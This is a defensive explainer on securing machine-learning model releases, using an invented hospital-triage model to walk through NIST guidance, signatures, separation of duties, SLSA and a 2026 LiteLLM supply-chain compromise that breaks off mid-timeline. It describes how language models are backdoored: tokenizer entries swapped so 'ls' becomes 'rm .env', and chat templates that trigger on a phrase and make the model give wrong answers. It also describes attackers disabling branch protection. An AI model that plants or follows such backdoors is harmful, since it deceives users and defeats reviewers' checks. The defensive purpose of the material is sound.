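# Secure release controls for machine-learning models: separating build, review and production access and blocking unapproved artifacts

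## What a model release contains and where it can be tampered with

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusted during training, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. In a model release, an organisation moves those numbers and a few smaller files from the machines that trained the model to the servers that answer users. Secure release controls are the rules and automatic checks that specify who may change each file and what evidence (test results, approvals) must exist before the files go live, and that block anything else from running.

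A tired engineer can put the wrong file on a server as easily as an attacker can, so release controls have to address mistakes as well as attacks. The main guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its profile for AI developers, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), covers unauthorized changes "both inadvertent and intentional".

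An invented company serves as the example throughout. It sells hospitals a chat model that sorts patients' messages by urgency, and it is about to release a new version, triage-7. Ana trains the model, Ben reviews it and Chloe runs production, meaning the servers that real users reach. Ana began with an open model that she downloaded and trained it further on the company's own data, a step known as fine-tuning. The release has six files:

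| File | What it does |
|---|---|
| Two weight files, 5 GB each | Hold the trained numbers |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to numbers and back |
| Configuration file | Describes the model's structure so that software can load it |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation into the format of the training data |
| Serving-settings file | Holds the options with which Chloe's servers start |

The *release bundle* is everything that determines how the deployed model behaves. For triage-7, it consists of these six files and the serving container, which packages the operating-system libraries with the program that runs the model. Some models' bundles also include custom code. An *artifact* is any single file or package in the bundle.

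### What a change to each part would do

Triage-7's weight files hold about five billion numbers, assuming the common size of two bytes each. Anyone who can replace these files can replace the whole model, perhaps with a copy that behaves normally until a message contains a particular phrase. Booth and colleagues warn that weights are open to malicious tampering and that some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly.

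The smaller files look like paperwork by comparison, and several of them can do nearly as much damage.

A language model works with numbers, so a tokenizer cuts text into pieces (tokens), looks up a number for each, and converts the model's output numbers back into text. The lookup table is a plain text file that anyone with write access can edit. In an example from NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, "deny" has the number 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If someone changes the entry for "deny" to 3499, the instruction "deny all unauthorized users" reaches the model as "allow all unauthorized users". An edit can also change the text that the model's output is converted into. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, took Phi-4, an open model that can operate software tools, and changed a single entry from `ls`, the command that lists files, to `rm .env`, which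 deletes a file where developers often keep passwords. When a user asked for a listing, the model produced the right number for `ls`, but the tool received `rm .env`. A similar edit in triage-7 would print "routine" wherever the model had chosen "urgent". Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* examines how small changes to tokenizer files can alter the number of tokens a text needs, and with it the cost and delay of every request.

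A chat template turns a list of messages into the single sequence of tokens that a chat model continues, and marks where each speaker begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows that these markers can differ even between two chat models fine-tuned from the same base. It also notes that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse, so even an accidental mix-up of templates is worth catching.

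A template is also a small program, and the server runs it on every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of eighteen open models, without changing the weights. If the user's message contained the phrase "please answer precisely", the added lines inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. They then asked 500 factual questions for each combination of template (clean or altered) and prompt (with or without the phrase). Average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% with the altered template and the phrase. It barely moved in the other conditions, so a reviewer who tested the altered model without knowing the phrase would have found nothing. The wrong answers were fluent. One model, for example, said that Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when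 the correct answer was the priesthood.

According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, the template can be in its own file or inside the tokenizer's configuration, and AWS urges customers to use only one. If Ben reviews the separate file but the server loads the copy in the configuration, he has reviewed the wrong program.

Most careless edits to the configuration file cause an obvious error, because a model with the wrong number of layers will not load. The dangerous entries are those that point somewhere else, such as a path to another repository from which the software will fetch files. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, searched 150,000 repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and a simple rule flagged 35,761 of them for entries of this kind. A flag alone is weak evidence of an attack, since only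 two of the 1,000 flagged repositories they examined closely, across this and two other kinds of suspicious entry, proved malicious. Attackers can use such entries but seldom seem to, at least on public repositories.

Custom code is the most direct way to tamper with a release, because it can do whatever the server's account can do. triage-7 has none. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, does not run such code unless an option allows it, and that option can be set in the serving settings.

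The file containing those settings can override most of the others. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists options that substitute a different chat template or tokenizer, load an add-on to the weights, reduce the weights' numerical precision, or select another version of the model. vLLM's *OpenAI compatible server* states that the server also applies a file named `generation_config.json` by default if the model's repository has one. triage-7 has no such file, so someone who added one could alter the model's default behaviour without changing any of the six files that Ben reviewed.

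Temperature is the best-measured setting. It controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token; at zero the model always takes the most likely one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) varied it on one open model. Up to 1.0, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on one safety test and between 5.2% and 6.4% on another. At 1.3 the shares were 8.3% and 14.1%. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at temperatures up to 2.0. Of the prompts that each model refused at temperature zero, an average of 91.9% were still refused. With ten tries per prompt, however, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer. A small change within the normal range probably does little harm, but a large change to this one setting can undo some of the safety behaviour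 that Ben tested.

### Digests and signatures

Two 5 GB files are too large to compare by eye, so release controls compare their digests. A *digest* is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing any byte changes the digest. If Ben records the six digests when he reviews the files and Chloe computes them again before starting the servers, a match means that she has the files he reviewed.

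The comparison is useful only if nobody could have changed Ben's list along with the files. Ben can make such a change detectable with a *signature*, a value he computes from the digest using a private key that he keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of Ben's private key signed that digest. Someone who replaces both the file and the list cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

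Both tools check only bytes, so a signed digest can show that the template is the one Ben approved, but not whether he noticed the extra ten lines.

### How models differ from ordinary software

Programmers have used digests and signatures for decades, and these methods still work for most of the release bundle. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes files whose behaviour is written in readable logic, such as templates, settings and container definitions, from trained files, whose behaviour nobody can work out by inspection. Ben can compare the old chat template with the new one and read what changed, but if he compared triage-6's weights with triage-7's, he would see billions of changed numbers, nearly all of them the normal result of training.

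With ordinary software, a second party can also detect a compromised build machine by rebuilding the program from the same source code on a clean machine and comparing digests. A mismatch points to tampering. This check does not work for model training. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. These differences grow over millions of training steps. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so a mismatch after retraining is not evidence of tampering. The digest authenticates Ana's file but does not show how she made it. Records of the file's origin, called provenance, provide some of that information.

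Comparing answers instead of weights does not solve the problem either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* ran one unchanged model twice at temperature zero, a setting expected to give identical output. Only 63% of the answers on one test and 55% on the other matched exactly. If Chloe's server gives different answers from Ben's test machine, she cannot conclude that someone changed a file.

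Code review tools work on text, line by line, and handle multi-gigabyte weight files badly. Teams therefore tend to keep weights in separate storage with its own passwords and permissions, where the rule that a colleague must approve every code change may not apply.

Derivatives of a base model include fine-tuned versions, adapters (small add-on files that work only with the exact base they were trained on), smaller models trained to imitate it, merged models, and quantized copies, which store the numbers less precisely to save memory. Quantized copies often keep the original's name although their answers can differ, so Ben may approve one triage-7 while Chloe serves a different one. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for quantized models, across about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face. The original developers typically leave this repackaging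 to volunteers.

Faults in a model can pass to the models derived from it. Fine-tuning does not rebuild the tokenizer, as Divyanshu notes, so a tampered one passes into every model built on the original. NVIDIA says hundreds of derivatives may share one tokenizer. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged as unsafe into 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 running applications. These numbers are small compared with the two million models on the site, but they show that people built on flagged models even though the flags were public.

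### From training run to live server

triage-7 reaches its users through a *pipeline*, the automated steps that build, test and deliver software or models. People start some of the steps and approve others; programs do the copying. An unapproved change can get in at every stage, and most of the routes below would work at more than one.

**The training run.** The base model Ana downloaded is the first component from outside. Some model formats can run code when a program loads the file, and in February 2024 researchers reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that carried such malicious code. If Ana had picked one of them, the attacker would have had access to the training machines before Ben had anything to review.

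**Evaluation.** Ben runs triage-7 through accuracy and safety tests. His testing software depends on packages written by strangers, which depend on further packages. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects pulled in 11,508 packages. An attacker who poisons one of them can run code wherever it is installed. LiteLLM, for example, is a tool for connecting applications to models. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a version of it that stole cloud credentials. On Ben's machine, a poisoned package could falsify the test scores or edit the template after the tests finish.

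After Ben approves the files, they go into a *model registry*, which stores each model version with its description and approval status. *Promotion* means moving a version from one status to the next, such as from candidate to production. The registry accepts uploads from anyone with a valid access token, a string of characters that works like a password. A thief who copies Ana's token from her laptop can upload a new chat template under the name triage-7. If the registry attaches Ben's approval to the name rather than to the digests, the altered version also counts as approved.

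**Deployment.** Chloe's systems fetch the approved files, start the container and direct users to it. Routing rules determine which version answers which user, so an insider with legitimate access can do harm here without altering any file in the registry. An engineer who thinks the review is too slow, or who has worse motives, could send a tenth of the hospital's messages to an unreviewed model, and triage-7's digests would all still be correct when checked later.

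**The live server** can end up running the wrong model through an honest mistake. Suppose Chloe's settings file names the model but leaves out the revision, the label that fixes an exact version. According to Red Hat's documentation, the server then uses the default version, which may have changed since Ben's review, so a routine restart after a power cut could bring a different model into use with patients. Files on the server's disk can also be altered. Tokenizers usually load from a local folder, and a person or program with write access can edit the copy there after every earlier check has passed, which is why NVIDIA recommends verifying files at run time as well as in storage.

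## What official guidance asks of developers

NIST has no guide specifically for releasing models. Its closest guidance is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices for producing any kind of software, and the AI profile by Booth and colleagues, which adapts the SSDF for AI developers. Together they offer Ana and Ben substantial guidance but Chloe much less, because neither extends to production.

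### The framework and its versions

The SSDF has four groups of practices:

- *Prepare the Organization* (PO) covers people, processes and tools, including written security requirements and protected environments for development and testing.
- *Protect the Software* (PS) covers guarding code against tampering and theft, and giving customers a way to check that what they received is genuine.
- *Produce Well-Secured Software* (PW) covers design, review, testing and the choice of outside components.
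- *Respond to Vulnerabilities* (RV) covers finding flaws after release, fixing them and tracing their causes.

Each practice consists of numbered tasks. Practice PS.1, for example, covers protecting code from unauthorized access and tampering, and its task PS.1.1 is to store code so that only authorized people, tools and services can access it. NIST adds optional examples of how a company might carry out each task. For PS.1.1, the draft revision *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) suggests having the code's owner approve every change by anyone else. If a company followed this example literally, nobody would check the owner's own changes, unless the owner were a team whose members reviewed each other's work.

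The SSDF describes outcomes and leaves the choice of tools to each company, so a firm of any size can use it. NIST states that it is not a checklist. Companies should choose practices based on risk, cost, feasibility and relevance, and define some key terms themselves, including "sensitive data", "qualified person" and "well-secured". As a result, two companies can both truthfully claim to follow the SSDF while using very different controls.

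NIST's project website, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, dates the framework's first draft to June 2019 and its first finished version to April 2020. Version 1.1 followed in February 2022 as Special Publication (SP) 800-218. In 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write a companion for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. NIST published the companion, an AI profile numbered SP 800-218A, in July 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but NIST still lists the profile as final. A later order from Trump called for an update to the SSDF itself, and NIST released a draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025.

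Version 1.2 of the SSDF does not appear to be final yet. NIST slides set a target of 31 March 2026 for the final text, but when NIST updated the project's overview page on 13 April, it still listed version 1.1 as final. The document history on the draft's page also lists nothing after the draft. A contract that cites the SSDF should therefore name a version, and for now the safe choice is 1.1.

The draft adds practices PO.6, on improving security processes over time, and PS.4, on reliable updates, including staged rollout and rollback. The AI profile builds on version 1.1, so it has no AI-specific advice on either.

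### The tasks that matter for a release

The AI profile has 48 tasks, six of which are not in version 1.1. Booth and colleagues rate 21 of the 48 High, 22 Medium and five Low. High means critically important for the security of AI model development compared with other tasks, while Low means beneficial but generally no more important than most. They offer the ratings as a starting point that each company should adjust. Nine tasks bear most directly on a release like triage-7:

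| Task | Aim | Priority | Main additions for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.5.1 | Separate and protect each development environment | High | Give people and programs only the access they need to training pipelines and model registries; monitor changes to models in the registry; watch for passwords and keys in plain text |
| PS.1.1 | Store code so that only authorized people and tools can reach it | High | Protect weights and pipelines as well as code; allow only indirect access to weights; consider barring all human access to them |
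| PS.1.3 | Protect weights and configuration from unauthorized access and change | High | Keep them apart from training data; monitor their integrity; add measures in proportion to risk, such as encryption, digests, signatures, multi-party authorization or machines with no network connection |
| PS.2.1 | Let customers verify that software is intact | Medium | Provide digests or signatures for the model, its components and its documentation; sign changes to the model |
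| PS.3.1 | Archive each release and its supporting data | Low | Keep records of the whole training process and the reasons for choosing the model; track versions of the tools that prepared the data |
| PS.3.2 | Keep and share provenance for every component | Medium | Track the origin of the model, its components and its derivatives, including the training libraries and pipelines |
| PW.4.4 | Check that outside components meet requirements | High | Verify the integrity, provenance and security of an acquired model before using it; scan and test it for malicious content |
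| PW.7.2 | Review or analyse code and record the problems | High | Scan all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors |
| RV.2.2 | Plan and carry out responses to vulnerabilities | High | Set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version and its components |

Multi-party authorization, which requires more than one person to approve an action, is the closest thing in the table to a rule that Ana cannot release her own model. But it appears only as one item in a list of possible measures. A company could encrypt its weights, let one engineer replace them alone, and still reasonably claim to have carried out PS.1.3. The suggestion to bar all human access to weights is weaker still, because Booth and colleagues label it a "consideration", which a company should think about doing, rather than a "recommendation", which it should do.

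A signature is the main way to detect a swapped file, but PS.2.1 has only a Medium rating, probably because its purpose is to help customers check what a supplier sends them. Signatures for a company's internal use come under PS.1.3, which has a High rating, though there too they are one option among several. If the triage-7 team completed only the High-priority tasks, it might never sign anything.

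The Low rating for archiving is harder to defend. Under RV.2.2, which is rated High, the company should know when to return to a previous version "and its components". Chloe can do that only if someone kept triage-6's weights, tokenizer, template and settings. A team that postponed archiving because of its Low rating could have good rollback criteria but no version to restore, since retraining would not recreate the old weights.

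Nobody can fully carry out PW.7.2. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning every model for backdoors, though they also warn that some models are too complex to inspect. Scans can find code hidden in a file, but they are much less able to show that a model with five billion trained parameters has no unwanted behaviour.

The tasks also don't name most of triage-7's smaller files. They mention weights and "configuration parameters", but not the tokenizer or the chat template. Both fit under a catch-all in PS.1.1 for any other model element whose integrity needs protection, but a hurried team could miss this, restrict access to the weights, and leave the template in a folder where any engineer could add a backdoor like the one Fogel and colleagues built. PW.9.1, the task of choosing secure default settings, has no additions for AI.

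### Where the guidance stops

Booth and colleagues put the deployment and operation of AI systems outside the profile's scope, as NIST did in version 1.1 of the SSDF. The profile covers sourcing data, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and building it into other software. It therefore contains a lot of guidance on how Ana's files should reach the registry and how Ben should test them, but almost none on what Chloe's servers should do when a file arrives without a valid signature.

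A signature gives no protection until a program checks it. Under PS.2.1, the supplier provides the means of checking and the customer is supposed to use them. When one company both builds and runs a model, there is no outside customer to do this. The company could sign all six files of triage-7 and store the signatures correctly, but still start the servers without checking the signatures.

The best material for filling the gap is older and has little to do with AI. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards for whole information systems, against human error as well as hostile attack. Several of its controls deal with changes to a running system:

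- CM-3, configuration change control: the organization decides which kinds of change need control, reviews each proposal with its security effects in mind, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record.
- CM-5, access restrictions for change: only authorized people can make changes. An optional extension requires two people to authorize a change before anyone carries it out.
- CM-14, signed components: the organization prevents the installation of specified components unless a check confirms that they carry a signature from a source it has approved.

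CM-14 comes close to describing a deployment gate. Its weakness for AI is that it covers only "specified" components. Each organization writes its own list, and NIST worded the control for software and firmware. A company that treats weights as data, or a chat template as a settings file, could leave both off the list and still satisfy the control. For triage-7, Chloe would need to list every part of the release bundle by name.

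The 1.2 draft gives developers some help finding these controls. Booth and colleagues link PS.1.1 to CM-5 and PS.4.1, the task of testing every release, to CM-3. The links are only reference numbers, so a developer has to look up each control and work out how it applies to a model.

In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, including one for AI developers. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and gives instructions for applying them to one kind of system. An overlay could settle whether CM-14 covers weights, tokenizers and templates by stating that they all count as components.

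National cyber agencies cover more of deployment, but in less detail. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with partners in other countries, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which has separate chapters on deployment and operation. The agencies advise developers to compute digests or signatures of model files as soon as training ends. A digest computed a week later cannot reveal changes made during that week.

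*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries, covers Chloe's side of the work. The agencies recommend using signatures and checksums to confirm where each file came from and that nobody has altered it. They also suggest inspecting an imported model in a separate secure area before running it in the organization's main environment. The agencies wrote it for organizations that run AI systems made by someone else, but a company that makes its own models can still use the advice if its production team treats the training team as an outside supplier. Chloe would then verify everything she receives from Ana.

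### What has legal or contractual force

For private companies, all of this guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. The main such requirement in the United States recently ended.

In September 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain a signed declaration, called a self-attestation, from each producer of the software they used, stating that the producer followed NIST's guidance on secure development. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), by lawyers at Covington, OMB and CISA issued a standard form in March 2024. If a producer could not sign, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product.

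In 2025, the Trump administration withdrew a plan to write the collection of these forms into the federal procurement regulations, which many in industry took as a sign of disfavour, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). The requirement itself remained until 23 January 2026, when OMB's director ended it. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, told each agency to set its own requirements according to its own risks.

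Agencies may still require the old form, and Vought lists SP 800-218 among the resources they can use. Their contracts may also require a supplier to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product, on request. For cloud platforms, Vought adds that the SBOM should cover the environment running in production. If the company sold triage-7 as a cloud service to a federal veterans' hospital, such a clause could require Chloe to list what is on her live servers, not just what Ana built. This covers more of deployment than the AI profile does, but an SBOM does not block anything.

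A private hospital can create the same obligations by contract. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that assigns each task to the model's producer, the system's producer or the customer, and sets out how each party will show it has done its part. A demanding customer may well influence a company of this size more than any regulator does.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on manufacturers of products with digital elements. They must protect programs and settings against unauthorized changes, keep a list of software components, and distribute updates securely. As adopted, the Act set a start date of 11 September 2026 for the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and 11 December 2027 for most other duties. The Act may not cover triage-7, because it excludes products that fall under the EU's medical-device regulation, and software that ranks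 patients by urgency could well be one of them. It also covers online services mainly where a product depends on them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chapter's security commitments focus on theft of unreleased weights and on insider threats, so they overlap with release controls in governing who can access the files. The chapter applies only to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model with five billion parameters is very unlikely to come near that threshold.

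The newest commitments come from the United States, where six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

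Companies under the Accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors and until 31 January 2027 to produce minimum standards on internal controls, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that board reviews also have a January date. Whether the standards will cover release controls should become clear when the companies produce them.

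The companies have to choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards, which is awkward. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had already argued in November that the deal contains a giant loophole, asking "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from strict rules about who may do the work, but the question is reasonable. The public learns little from an auditor's report without knowing what the auditor checked and how the company chose the auditor.

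### Do frameworks just produce paperwork?

In his memo, Vought makes this complaint bluntly, saying the old federal policy imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also argues that the policy ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs.

A company filled in the federal form about its own practices, largely in terms it had defined itself. The triage-7 company could have signed one in March, truthfully declaring that it restricted access to its code and weights, and the form could have stayed on file all year while Ana's access token sat unprotected on her laptop. NIST writes that following the SSDF "should help" producers reduce the number of vulnerabilities, but offers no measurement of how much. A small company could reasonably wonder whether the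 hours would be better spent fixing its servers.

But the memo is just as short of evidence, since Vought gives no figures for what the forms cost or how little they achieved. Abolishing a shared form may not reduce the paperwork, because every agency can now create its own. The Covington lawyers are unsure whether, or how quickly, agencies will do so. They advise suppliers not to treat the change as permission to neglect security, partly because changes to software development take a long time.

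The complaint about paperwork applies much more to declarations than to the tasks. Under PO.3.3, a medium-priority task in the AI profile, a company sets up its tools to produce evidence as they work. If the registry records who approved which digest, and the server logs each signature it checked, nobody has to write a separate account of the process. An auditor can compare the two records and find the day on which they disagree. These records take little work to produce once the control exists and are hard to produce without it, whereas a manager can sign a declaration even if the control was never built.

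The SSDF (SP 800-218) permits either approach, and a company under time pressure will tend to choose the one that takes less work. A hospital that wants to know how triage-7 reaches its patients would therefore learn more by asking for last month's deployment log than by asking whether the company follows the SSDF.

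## Separating build, review and production access

Most of the attacks on triage-7 described so far need only one person's access. A thief with Ana's token can upload a new chat template, and an engineer with access to Chloe's servers can edit the tokenizer on disk. *Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that no single person or credential can complete it. It depends on *least privilege*, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs.

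### Who can touch what

Two programs do much of the work in triage-7's pipeline. The build service runs Ana's training code and packages the result, and the deployment service copies approved files to the production servers. A sensible division of access would look like this:

| | Training code | Weights | Approval records | Registry | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Proposes changes | Tests them through an interface | Reads | Reads | None |
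| Ben | Reviews changes | Tests them through an interface | Approves or rejects | Reads | None |
| Chloe | None | None | Reads | Reads | Starts, stops and rolls back approved versions |
| Build service | Reads | Creates | None | Adds new versions but cannot alter old ones | None |
| Deployment service | None | Reads | Reads | Reads | Installs approved versions |

The template, tokenizer and configuration file are kept with the training code under the same rules. Chloe's serving settings have their own repository, where she proposes changes and Ben approves them.

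No person in the table can write to the registry or put a file on a production server. Only the programs can, so an attacker has to deceive a program or collect enough permissions to instruct it. Some collections are much worse than others:

- **Proposing and approving.** Anyone with both Ana's and Ben's permissions can add ten lines to the template and approve them. Every later check passes, because the approval is genuine and the digest matches.
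- **Approving and adding to the registry.** Someone with Ben's permissions and the build service's can skip training altogether, upload weights from anywhere and mark them as approved.
- **Writing training code and adding to the registry.** Ana could submit weights that her code never produced. Ben would still test them, but his tests would probably miss a hidden trigger phrase, and the record of the weights' origin would be false.
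- **Writing directly to production.** This permission needs no partner. If Chloe can edit files on a live server, Ben's approval protects nothing, which is why the table lets her start and stop versions but not change them.

Ana and Chloe could not release an unapproved model even if they worked together, because the deployment service requires Ben's approval. Ben and Chloe could do some harm by approving and starting a candidate that had failed its tests, but they could not create a malicious one.

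The table also leaves out the administrator who can change everyone else's permissions, and who therefore has every combination listed.

### Separate environments

Permissions give little protection if everything runs in one place. Suppose the company keeps training, testing and production in a single cloud account, and Ana is an administrator of it because she sometimes needs extra graphics processors. She can reach Chloe's servers even if the permissions table doesn't allow it. Separating the environments, which NIST asks for in PO.5.1, enforces the table's limits, so an attacker has to break through them.

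The company can begin by giving training, review and production separate cloud accounts, each with its own administrators. A permission in one account then has no effect in the others. The usual weak point is the login system, because anyone who can reset everybody's password can enter all three accounts.

Separate networks limit how far an attack can spread. If production refuses connections from the training machines, malicious code in a downloaded base model could take over Ana's machines but would still have no direct path to the hospital's messages. OpenAI tightened its research networks in a similar way in 2026, after an incident involving Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company designed the controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not give an attacker unauthorized access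 to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions people hold all the time rather than for one job.

Build machines need a stricter rule that bars all logins. If Ana could log in to one, she could swap the weights after training ended and before the build service computed their digest. Instead, the machine starts from a clean image, fetches the reviewed code, runs it, uploads the result and erases itself. If the run fails, Ana reads the logs and proposes a fix. This is tedious when a run fails after thirty hours, so a reasonable compromise is to allow logins on research machines and forbid them only for the run that produces a release candidate.

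Delivery into production should go one way. The build service adds a version to the registry, and the deployment service, which sits inside production, fetches it with a read-only credential. The training side never pushes anything to the live servers, so an attacker who controlled the whole training environment could add a bad candidate to the registry but could not make production fetch it. The read-only credential also protects the registry from production, because an attacker who took over a public-facing server could not use it to plant a file that would survive a reinstallation. Logs still have to leave production, but they can use a separate channel that carries no release files.

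### Rules that make a second approval real

A company can require two approvals and gain almost nothing, for example if Ana can edit the template after Ben has approved it. The specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) has detailed rules against such loopholes. SLSA grades how well producers protect and record the origin of software, and SLSA's *Source* covers the code from which they build it. It has four levels:

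1. The organization keeps its code in a version control system, which stores every past state of the files.
2. The system preserves the full history and issues attestations (signed statements) recording who made each change and when.
3. The system enforces the organization's own rules on protected branches. A branch is a line of development, such as the one that releases come from.
4. Two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in.

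Level 4 rules out self-approval. It requires two different trusted people for each change, either an uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. The second option covers changes from outsiders, who may propose code but whose approval does not count.

Approval applies only to the final version. If Ben approves Ana's template on Monday and she corrects a typo on Tuesday, Ben has to review it again. Otherwise, she could have him approve a harmless draft and then add a backdoor. If Ben fixes the typo himself, Ana has to review his edit.

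An approval is also valid only for a particular context, such as one branch of one repository. If someone moves reviewed code elsewhere, it needs another review, unless the move is a well-understood automatic step such as creating a release branch. Ben's approval of triage-7 for a test server should not allow it to be used with patients.

The reviewer must be able to see what the change does. SLSA requires a readable comparison for text files, but for other files it only recommends an interpretation people can understand, such as showing where a binary file came from. Ben can therefore review the template properly, but when he approves the weights, he is in effect approving the training code, the records of the run and the test results. That approval should name the weights' digest so that it cannot be reused for another file.

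Rules also have to stay on. If someone disables a rule and changes the code, SLSA treats the protection as broken and counts it again from a new starting point. Anyone who checks the attestations can see the gap, but this doesn't prevent someone from creating one. SLSA recommends that an administrator need a second person to erase history permanently, but it recommends nothing similar for changing the security settings.

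SLSA also leaves open how people prove who they are. Its current source requirements state only that the system must identify and authenticate them. An early version defined strong authentication as a login that identifies a specific person and resists theft, for example one using a hardware security key.

### How much a second approver helps

Suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over Ana's account and a 2% chance of taking over Ben's, and that the two events have nothing to do with each other. The chance of both is

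0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

A second approver would then make a successful attack fifty times less likely. Now add a 0.5% chance of a single event that defeats both people at once, such as a thief taking over the login system. The total becomes

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0004) ≈ 0.0054, or about 0.54%.

More than 90% of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. With only one approver, the total risk would be about 2.5%, so adding the second reduces it by a factor of less than five.

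These probabilities are invented, but they are useful for deciding where to spend effort. If training halved Ana's and Ben's separate risks, the total would fall only to 0.51%. Adding a third approver exposed to the same shared cause would bring it to 0.50%, while halving the risk from the shared cause would bring it to 0.29%. The company should therefore check what Ana and Ben have in common before it adds Chloe as an approver. They might use the same password manager, report to the same manager, or have left their tokens on the same server.

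### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM, a tool for connecting applications to models, faced this problem in October. The project had rebuilt its release pipeline after attackers compromised the tool earlier in the year. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists isolated environments, stronger security gates and safer release separation among the improvements. Normally, an authorized engineer had to start a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office had to approve it.

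The trouble began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. But nobody cancelled the master key, according to LiteLLM's own account of the attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026).

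On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. Staff had given the platform a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes on GitHub, which hosted LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, and nobody had restricted its permissions, so an agent that only needed to propose changes could change any repository or rule. The token also bypassed two-factor authentication, because GitHub issues this type of token after the owner has passed that check and does not repeat the check before sensitive actions.

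The attacker used the owner's access to steal two more tokens the same evening. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (Lakshmanan, 2026) reports that the attacker added code to temporary branches of two internal repositories. LiteLLM's automated build system ran the code, which sent the tokens to an outside address. The attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. The tokens belonged to two engineers with maintainer privileges, so the attacker now controlled three identities.

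Eleven days passed before the attacker published anything. The attacker first tried to get a change approved that would make the release program fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository, Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. The approval rules on the release program's repository were strict enough to block this attempt, even though the attacker held several accounts. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

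The rest of the attack took a little over four hours:

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the branch protection and redirects the release program |
| 11:39–11:40 | Version 1.107.0, containing malware, appears on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages |
| 11:46 | Infected container images appear |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
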